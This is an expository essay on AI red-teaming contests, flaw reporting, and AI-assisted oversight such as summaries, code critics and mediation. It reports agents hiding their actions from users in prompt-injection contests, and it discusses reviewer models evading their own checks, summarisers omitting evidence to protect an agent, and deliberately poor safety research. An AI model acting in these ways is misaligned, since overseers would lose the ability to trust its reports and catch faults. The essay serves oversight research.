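AI red teams have searched on a much larger scale. In an early exercise, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 people to get Anthropic's models to behave badly. The next year, visitors to the hacker convention DEF CON spent two and a half days testing chatbots from eight companies and organisations on 21 topics ranging from cybersecurity to misinformation, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*.

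Recent competitions have focused on AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest with 22 models and more than \$170,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested 13 models against hostile instructions planted in material such as emails and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid its actions from its user.

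| Exercise | People | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 38,961 | Attackers rated about 35% successful |
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | 2,702 submissions |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | More than 62,000 successes |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 successes |

The number of conversations at DEF CON comes from *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, and the number of submissions comes from ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. The ITPro Today article also reports that participants found it hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them state falsehoods.

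Making many attempts doesn't guarantee that a red team will cover the range of possible attacks. In Ganguli and colleagues' exercise, about 50 people made 80% of the attacks. Most participants earned money for each set of five conversations, and some produced many nearly identical attacks by changing a word or two. The models' training data included computer code, yet the researchers saw no attacks involving code in almost 39,000 attempts. In their own informal testing, they had also found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the collected attacks. The researchers could have directed people to these areas with one sentence of instruction, but they had deliberately kept the instructions open to encourage creativity.

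The participants also disagreed about what they had found. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated how well the attack had worked. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 when they compared the attacker's and reviewers' ratings on a five-point scale, and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Among the reviewers alone, it was 0.55 for success or failure, which means two reviewers would agree about 78% of the time if half the attacks succeeded. How to judge success is still a research topic, as the title of *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) suggests.

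The newer competitions avoided some of this disagreement by setting precise targets, such as making an agent take a particular forbidden action. In the 2025 contest, participants got every model to break its rules in every scenario. Automated judges made the first decisions, and human experts heard appeals. Reading all 1.8 million attempts at one minute each would have taken people 30,000 hours.

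When a contest has fixed targets, contestants look for new ways to cause a known kind of failure, which is easier than discovering a kind nobody has thought of. Some targets are still hard to reach. In the ten-day contest described in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025), about 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last. Dziemian and colleagues report that contestants reached all 37 targets on the weakest models but only 13 on the strongest, Claude Opus 4.5, after about 12,000 attempts.

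Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the groups each came from a single person, a different one each time, and nine people contributed to the fifth. A team of ten picked at random from the 464 contestants would have had only about an 8% chance of including at least one of those four people.

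For an organisation with a small red team, this favours recruiting a wider range of people over giving existing members more time to talk. But once someone has found an attack that works almost anywhere, sharing it is very valuable because colleagues can reuse it with small changes. Contestants competing for prizes have a reason to keep such an attack to themselves. None of these exercises tested whether teams that shared their findings did better than teams that didn't, so they can't show how much sharing would have added.

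### From a find to a fix

Finding a fault makes a system safer only if someone acts on it. A developer usually has to read the report, check whether it duplicates an earlier one, rate its severity and repair the fault. DEF CON's 2024 exercise tested the earlier of these steps. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes it as less flashy and more procedural than the previous year's event.

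*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people submitted 200 reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants had to show that the model systematically failed to behave as documented. The judges compared assessing each report to a small peer review, and they fully reviewed only the reports that passed quick initial checks. In most reports the flaw seemed insignificant, often because the participant had given a single example of a known weakness, so the judges returned them at the first stage.

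If a full review takes an hour, reviewing all 200 reports would take 200 hours. A five-minute first look at each, followed by a full review of one in four, would take about 67 hours. But a first look at one report at a time could easily drop both halves of Ana and Ben's break-in, as a hierarchy that ranks incidents would.

Checking for duplicates also takes longer as reports accumulate. Two hundred reports make 19,900 pairs to compare. If the judges first sort them into 20 topics of ten reports each, only 900 pairs remain, but they will miss any connection between reports on different topics. McGregor and colleagues suggest publishing accepted reports, so that participants can see what a good one looks like and judges have less explaining and duplicate checking to do.

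More conversation did help some findings get accepted. One security engineer began by submitting single examples, which the judges rejected. The judges then introduced \$50 awards for interesting examples, alongside \$500 awards for evidence of a systematic flaw. The smaller award drew so many similar reports that after the first day the judges stopped paying it for the most common kind. The engineer was frustrated, but after several discussions with the judges he produced stronger evidence and eventually earned \$2,350. McGregor and colleagues think the event would have failed without such conversations. The conversations support the weak form of the bottleneck claim, though they also took up the time of the people who had to read the reports.

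Even after a report is accepted, the repair may be delayed. At Lucent, Porter and Votta found that the author's and reviewers' workloads did not significantly delay the work before an inspection meeting. After the meeting, a backlog of other inspections and repairs caused delays, and authors seemed to put off repairs to finish writing new code. They already knew about the faults, so faster reporting would not have sped up the repairs.

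AI developers have sometimes been slow to act as well. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that their public responses to research on weaknesses were muted, and that most of the weaknesses remained after researchers contacted the companies. In one exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT after researchers published their findings, which they did 90 days after first telling the company. Security researchers often give about that much notice before publishing, so the 90 days don't show how long the fix took. These cases are from the early years of chatbots, but they show that developers can receive a complete report of a weakness and still do little about it.

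### Faults that several developers share

Communication is a more serious problem between organisations. An attack on one company's model often works on another's, so a dozen developers may urgently need to see a report about a single model. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their test set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model.

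In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Researchers often didn't know where to send a report. Organisations that received one rarely passed it on, so a person who found a flaw in several companies' models had to report it to each company separately. The forms asked for between 7 and 53 pieces of information and classified flaws in different ways. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

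To reproduce a flaw, a developer may need to know the model's exact version, the product the person was using and their location, but most of the forms asked only for the model's name. The missing details would have fit in one line, but as with hospital handovers, people had no prompt to include them.

Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, that can send one report to several developers and public databases. Its questions depend on the type of flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly proposes coordination centres that would label reports by model and type of harm. A company could subscribe to reports about its own models, and a government agency could subscribe to those about cybersecurity. Both approaches would save people from having to enter the same details repeatedly and work out who needs to know.

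They would do less about organisations' reasons for keeping quiet. Ganguli and colleagues point out that red-team results can embarrass a company, contain offensive material or reveal sensitive details about its system. People could also use a published attack to cause harm. Dziemian and colleagues dealt with this by giving each participating company only the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones. Only the British and American governments' AI institutes received the full set. A company could therefore miss an attack that would have worked on its own model if contestants had used it only against a competitor's, unless the organisers or one of the institutes warned it.

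## Using AI to carry information between overseers

FLARE-AI saves researchers from retyping a report for every company that needs it. Language models can take over much more of the communication, because they can read a log or many colleagues' opinions in minutes and write a short text about them for each person involved. Overseers can use them to summarise evidence for several reviewers, criticise a piece of work so that reviewers know where to look, or draft a statement that a divided group can accept.

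### Summarising evidence

Suppose the five reviewers give their 1,000-page log to an AI.

1. They tell it what they want to know, such as whether the agent used access it shouldn't have had.
2. The AI goes through the log in sections and notes every entry that might matter.
3. It condenses its notes into 1,500 words, with a page number beside each statement.
4. Each reviewer reads the summary in about six minutes and opens the pages they want to check.

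If the reviewers split the log among themselves, each would read for ten and a half hours before the meeting started. An AI summary can spare them that reading, and it can show both halves of the break-in side by side, so Ana and Ben don't have to tell each other anything. But the summary will include both halves only if the AI notes the copied password in step 2, when the copying looks like a routine backup. An AI that reads the log in sections faces the same difficulty as Ana.

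A court can rule against someone who never answers a lawsuit, but a person still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gives reviewers citations to the evidence for each requirement. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 6.0%, and they spent more than 25% less time on each requirement. The assistant generally made them more precise, and there was no evidence that they overlooked more.

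Those reviewers worked alone, so the study is about reading time rather than communication. Group experiments are harder to interpret. The facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested did much more than summarise, so nobody can tell how much its summaries contributed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models support deliberation.

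People on Community Notes already use AI-written text in group decisions every day. The raters hold that text to a high standard, but they can't do anything about a misleading post unless a person or a program has written a note on it.

### Pointing reviewers to the fault

A critic leaves the material unchanged and points people to the parts worth checking. Given a program, for example, it quotes a few lines and explains what may be wrong with them.

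In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that critiques code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. CriticGPT and other contractors then reviewed the altered code. Raters compared four critiques of the same code at a time, without knowing who or what had written them.

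The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per critique, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. Raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. For naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, they preferred AI critiques 63% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the contractors' shortfall to shorter reviews, gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs, in that order. Better communication with a colleague might have filled some of the knowledge gaps, but it wouldn't have made the reviews longer.

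When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they wrote more thorough critiques than when they worked alone. These critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but were not more thorough. Contractors often deleted comments and added them less often, so their main contribution was to filter the AI's comments.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did this for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference arises because CriticGPT selected which answers people rechecked, but that selection is a critic's main purpose.

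McAleese and colleagues used short programs in this experiment and did not study bugs that stretch across many lines. Ana and Ben's break-in is spread across many lines of a log, so the results don't show that a critic would find it.

Newer AI reviewers still notice different things from people. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the files in which developers write instructions for AI agents. People pointed out something missing from the file in 24.6% of their comments, compared with 5.4% of the AI's, while the AI commented far more on formatting. When a person and an AI reviewed the same AI-written file, the person caught a concern that the AI had missed in 109 of 139 cases. In a separate test, three AI reviewers reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The scoring was strict and gave the AI no credit for valid concerns that no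 person had raised.

AI can be better than humans at tedious checking. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. Several praised the AI for going through a paper's code and finding discrepancies. One thought the human reviewers were very good and the AI was better only at checking code. A team with both kinds of reviewer could therefore catch more problems than a team twice its size with only one kind.

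### AI review of every code change

By late 2025, an AI reviewer was checking every code change that OpenAI's staff proposed for the company's internal software. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe how they designed it. The reviewer can read the surrounding code and run programs, and it found more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than a reviewer that saw only the changed lines.

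They deliberately let it miss some faults, because engineers stop using a tool that bothers them too often. A comment is worth making if this value is positive:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{saving} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

Suppose a correct comment saves two hours, any comment takes 15 minutes to check, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing 20 minutes. A comment with a 60% chance of being correct is worth 49 minutes on average. One with a 10% chance loses 21 minutes on average, so the AI should withhold it. But if a correct comment would prevent a break-in that would take 1,000 hours to clean up, even a 1% chance of being correct makes the comment worth more than nine hours.

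A threshold that suits ordinary programming could therefore suppress the faint suspicions that a safety team needs to combine. Ana's copied password would probably fall below it. Trębacz and colleagues let teams change the threshold with written instructions, which helps if somebody has thought about it beforehand.

Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate is only a rough measure of the comments' quality, since authors may give in to a comment without being convinced. By October 2025 the system was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users. If people did those reviews at ten minutes each, the work would occupy about 2,100 of them full time.

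### Assistants trained for oversight

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-founded the AI oversight organisation Transluce, argues that overseers shouldn't rely on general-purpose chatbots for this work, because chatbots will become superhuman at oversight only when AI is superhuman in general, and by then it will be too late. He wants developers to train specialised assistants that are superhuman specifically at helping people oversee other AI systems.

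Steinhardt's main reason for optimism is that many oversight tasks are hard to do but easy to check. Finding a conversation in which a chatbot encourages self-harm may take an enormous search, but another AI can usually recognise one, so developers can use its assessment as an automatic score for training. Steinhardt's group trained a small model that described what activates individual neurons in an AI system better than GPT-4 did, though GPT-4 was probably about ten times its size. The break-in also fits his premise well, since the right pair of pages is hard to find but quick to judge.

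Transluce's tool Docent shows how such an assistant would work with people. An AI reads a collection of agent transcripts, which can contain 400 million tokens, or about ten years of full-time reading for one person. The user starts with a vague worry, such as whether the agent cheats on its tests. The assistant shows examples and asks follow-up questions until the user has a precise question and an answer with evidence. This helps people work out what to ask, which a faster communication channel would not do.

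Steinhardt would judge an assistant by whether people who have used it can correctly answer probing questions about the AI system. This comes close to measuring information loss directly, because it tests what the overseer has learned rather than how good the report looks.

One reader objected that a capable system could learn to deceive the assistant, especially if developers train the system against the assistant's verdicts. The reader also pointed out that some faults, such as an AI deliberately doing poor safety research, are hard to confirm even after someone suspects them. Steinhardt hopes people can break such faults down into simpler ones they can check. That depends on finding good ways to divide a problem, which Ought's volunteers found difficult. Steinhardt also thinks assistants much smaller than the leading models are less likely to develop strange behaviour.

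### Drafting a statement a group can accept

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler et al. (2024) trained an AI to mediate between people who disagree about social and political questions. Members of a group write their opinions, and the AI drafts a statement of what they have in common. The members criticise the draft, and the AI revises it.

*Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes a study of AI mediation with 5,734 participants. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the AI's mediation, but not after members simply shared their opinions with one another.

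So passing on people's opinions was not enough to bring them together, and somebody had to work out what they had in common. But the study measured agreement, and most political questions have no established correct answer. This limits what it shows about overseers, who need to be right and could agree on a wrong answer.

A release committee that used such a mediator could lose the fact it most needed. Suppose four members are satisfied with a model and the fifth, Ben, has seen a login he can't explain. All five might accept the statement "The safeguards are adequate, with some access questions to follow up." The chief executive would then read a summary that doesn't mention a possible break-in. Human mediators might write the same thing, since their statements and the AI's did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's position. Attaching each member's original opinion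 would take almost no work and would let the chief executive see what Ben reported.

### Replacing the second radiologist

The largest experiment on AI in a team of human checkers is a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI helped decide which scans needed the second radiologist.

The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans. About 92% of the women in the AI group had a single human reader. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

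| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |

The first row and the last two come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not worse.

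With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings but held about as many consensus meetings, in which two radiologists look at a difficult scan again and decide together. The share of readings done in these meetings therefore rose from about 3.6% to 6.6%, which is still small.

This only partly shows that the radiologists hadn't needed to communicate. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. For most women in the AI group, the trial removed both the second radiologist and this communication, and added a score and sometimes marks from the AI. Screening improved overall, but because these changes happened together, nobody can say how much seeing the first assessment had helped. The trial also didn't test what would happen if two radiologists communicated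 better.

Every radiologist in the trial could see the whole scan. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI can replace much of the second reading when one person can see everything relevant, but it did not test whether AI can connect evidence divided among team members. The AI's score carried only about 3.3 bits, and radiologists did not follow it automatically. Their instructions were to call back women with the very highest scores unless the alarm was obviously false, and they called back 38.9% of them.

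A smaller study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), looked at how people treat an AI's opinion when the AI takes the place of a colleague. Four radiologists gave second opinions on mammograms from 220 women. The first opinion came from either a radiologist or an AI, and the second readers knew which in only half of the cases. Final decisions were right 85.0% of the time after a human first reader and 80.8% after the AI, mainly because this AI raised more false alarms.

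Giving second readers one bit of information, whether a person or an AI had given the first opinion, raised the share of first readers' errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, so they needed a good reason for each mark too.

### When everyone relies on the same summary

If five reviewers read a file separately and each has a 60% chance of noticing the decisive entry, all five will miss it about 1% of the time. Suppose they instead read the same AI summary, which includes the entry 90% of the time, and all of them understand it when it is there. Each reviewer's chance of learning about the entry rises from 60% to 90%, but the whole group now misses it 10% of the time, about ten times as often as before.

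The five reviewers now share every omission in the summary, so their errors are correlated. An experiment that tests reviewers one at a time, like the one on default judgments, would not detect this correlation and would count the change as a success. Separate summaries from several AI models would help, but less than the number of models suggests, because the models' errors overlap too.

Reviewers also can't see what a summary leaves out, because its page numbers only help them check the statements it includes. Reading 50 random pages of the log takes more than two and a half hours and gives them about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the two pages that reveal the break-in.

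A better check is to plant entries in the log, as the contractors planted bugs for CriticGPT, and count how many reach the summary. If all 60 planted entries do, the team can be about 95% confident that the AI misses fewer than one in 20 entries of that kind. The team learns little about kinds of entry that nobody thought to plant. Steinhardt suggests comparing summaries in pairs, so that an incomplete summary loses to one that includes what it left out. As with debate between AI systems, this works only if one of the two summarizers has found the missing entry.

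The AI that writes the summary may also share the blind spots of the AI under review. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five short programs. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run. When recognising a bug depended on knowing the program's purpose, which nobody had written down, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. These tests are tiny, but they suggest that adding an AI reviewer from another company can help, and that a written specification may help more.

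At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written by the AI alone, compared with 53% for code written by people. When the reviewer had less compute, its ability to find known faults also fell faster on AI-written code. Trębacz and colleagues consider it about equally effective on both so far, but they watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks. The danger is greater with summaries, because an AI protecting the agent could leave out page 150 and every citation in its summary would still be correct.

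In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that some people had started treating a clean AI review as proof that code was safe to use. Information that is easy to get can lead people to check less, even if nobody intends it.

### When the overseer is wrong

Someone still has to decide whether the AI's report is right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less to solve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under \$3.

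At first Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. The researchers went back to the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in each case.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. Experts examined 152 cases, from three collections of physics problems, in which graders had marked every attempt by a leading model wrong. The model was at fault in four cases, and the question, the official solution or the grading was at fault in the other 148. Some of these faults were trivial failures of communication. For example, one grading program gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the official answer was written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is equal. For others, a specialist had to rework the physics.

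As AI improves, a disagreement between a person and the AI is more likely to mean that the person is wrong. Suppose an expert's answer key is right on 95% of problems, the AI's errors are independent of the expert's, and the two always give different answers when both are wrong.

| AI's accuracy | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 98% | 71% |

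An overseer who always trusts the key loses little accuracy when the AI is right 60% of the time. When the AI is right 98% of the time, an overseer who overrules it to match the key would usually be replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. Always trusting the AI would then be more accurate on average, but the overseer would no longer be checking anything.

Settling such a disagreement takes expertise and time, however quickly the two answers arrive. Trębacz several times thought an AI comment on her own code was wrong, and found out only after an hour of investigation that it was right, though the comment would have taken seconds to read. At an hour each, one engineer could settle 40 disputed comments in a working week. Few organisations have a world expert who can spend a day on every disputed answer.

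Physics problems with a definite answer are also easier to settle than most oversight questions. Two experts can rework a calculation until they find the error, but they may never agree on whether an agent's odd behaviour was careless or deliberate. Even in physics, Chandra and colleagues found the mistakes in the official solutions only because Astra's answers differed from them. If Astra had made the same mistakes as the experts, its answers would have counted as correct.
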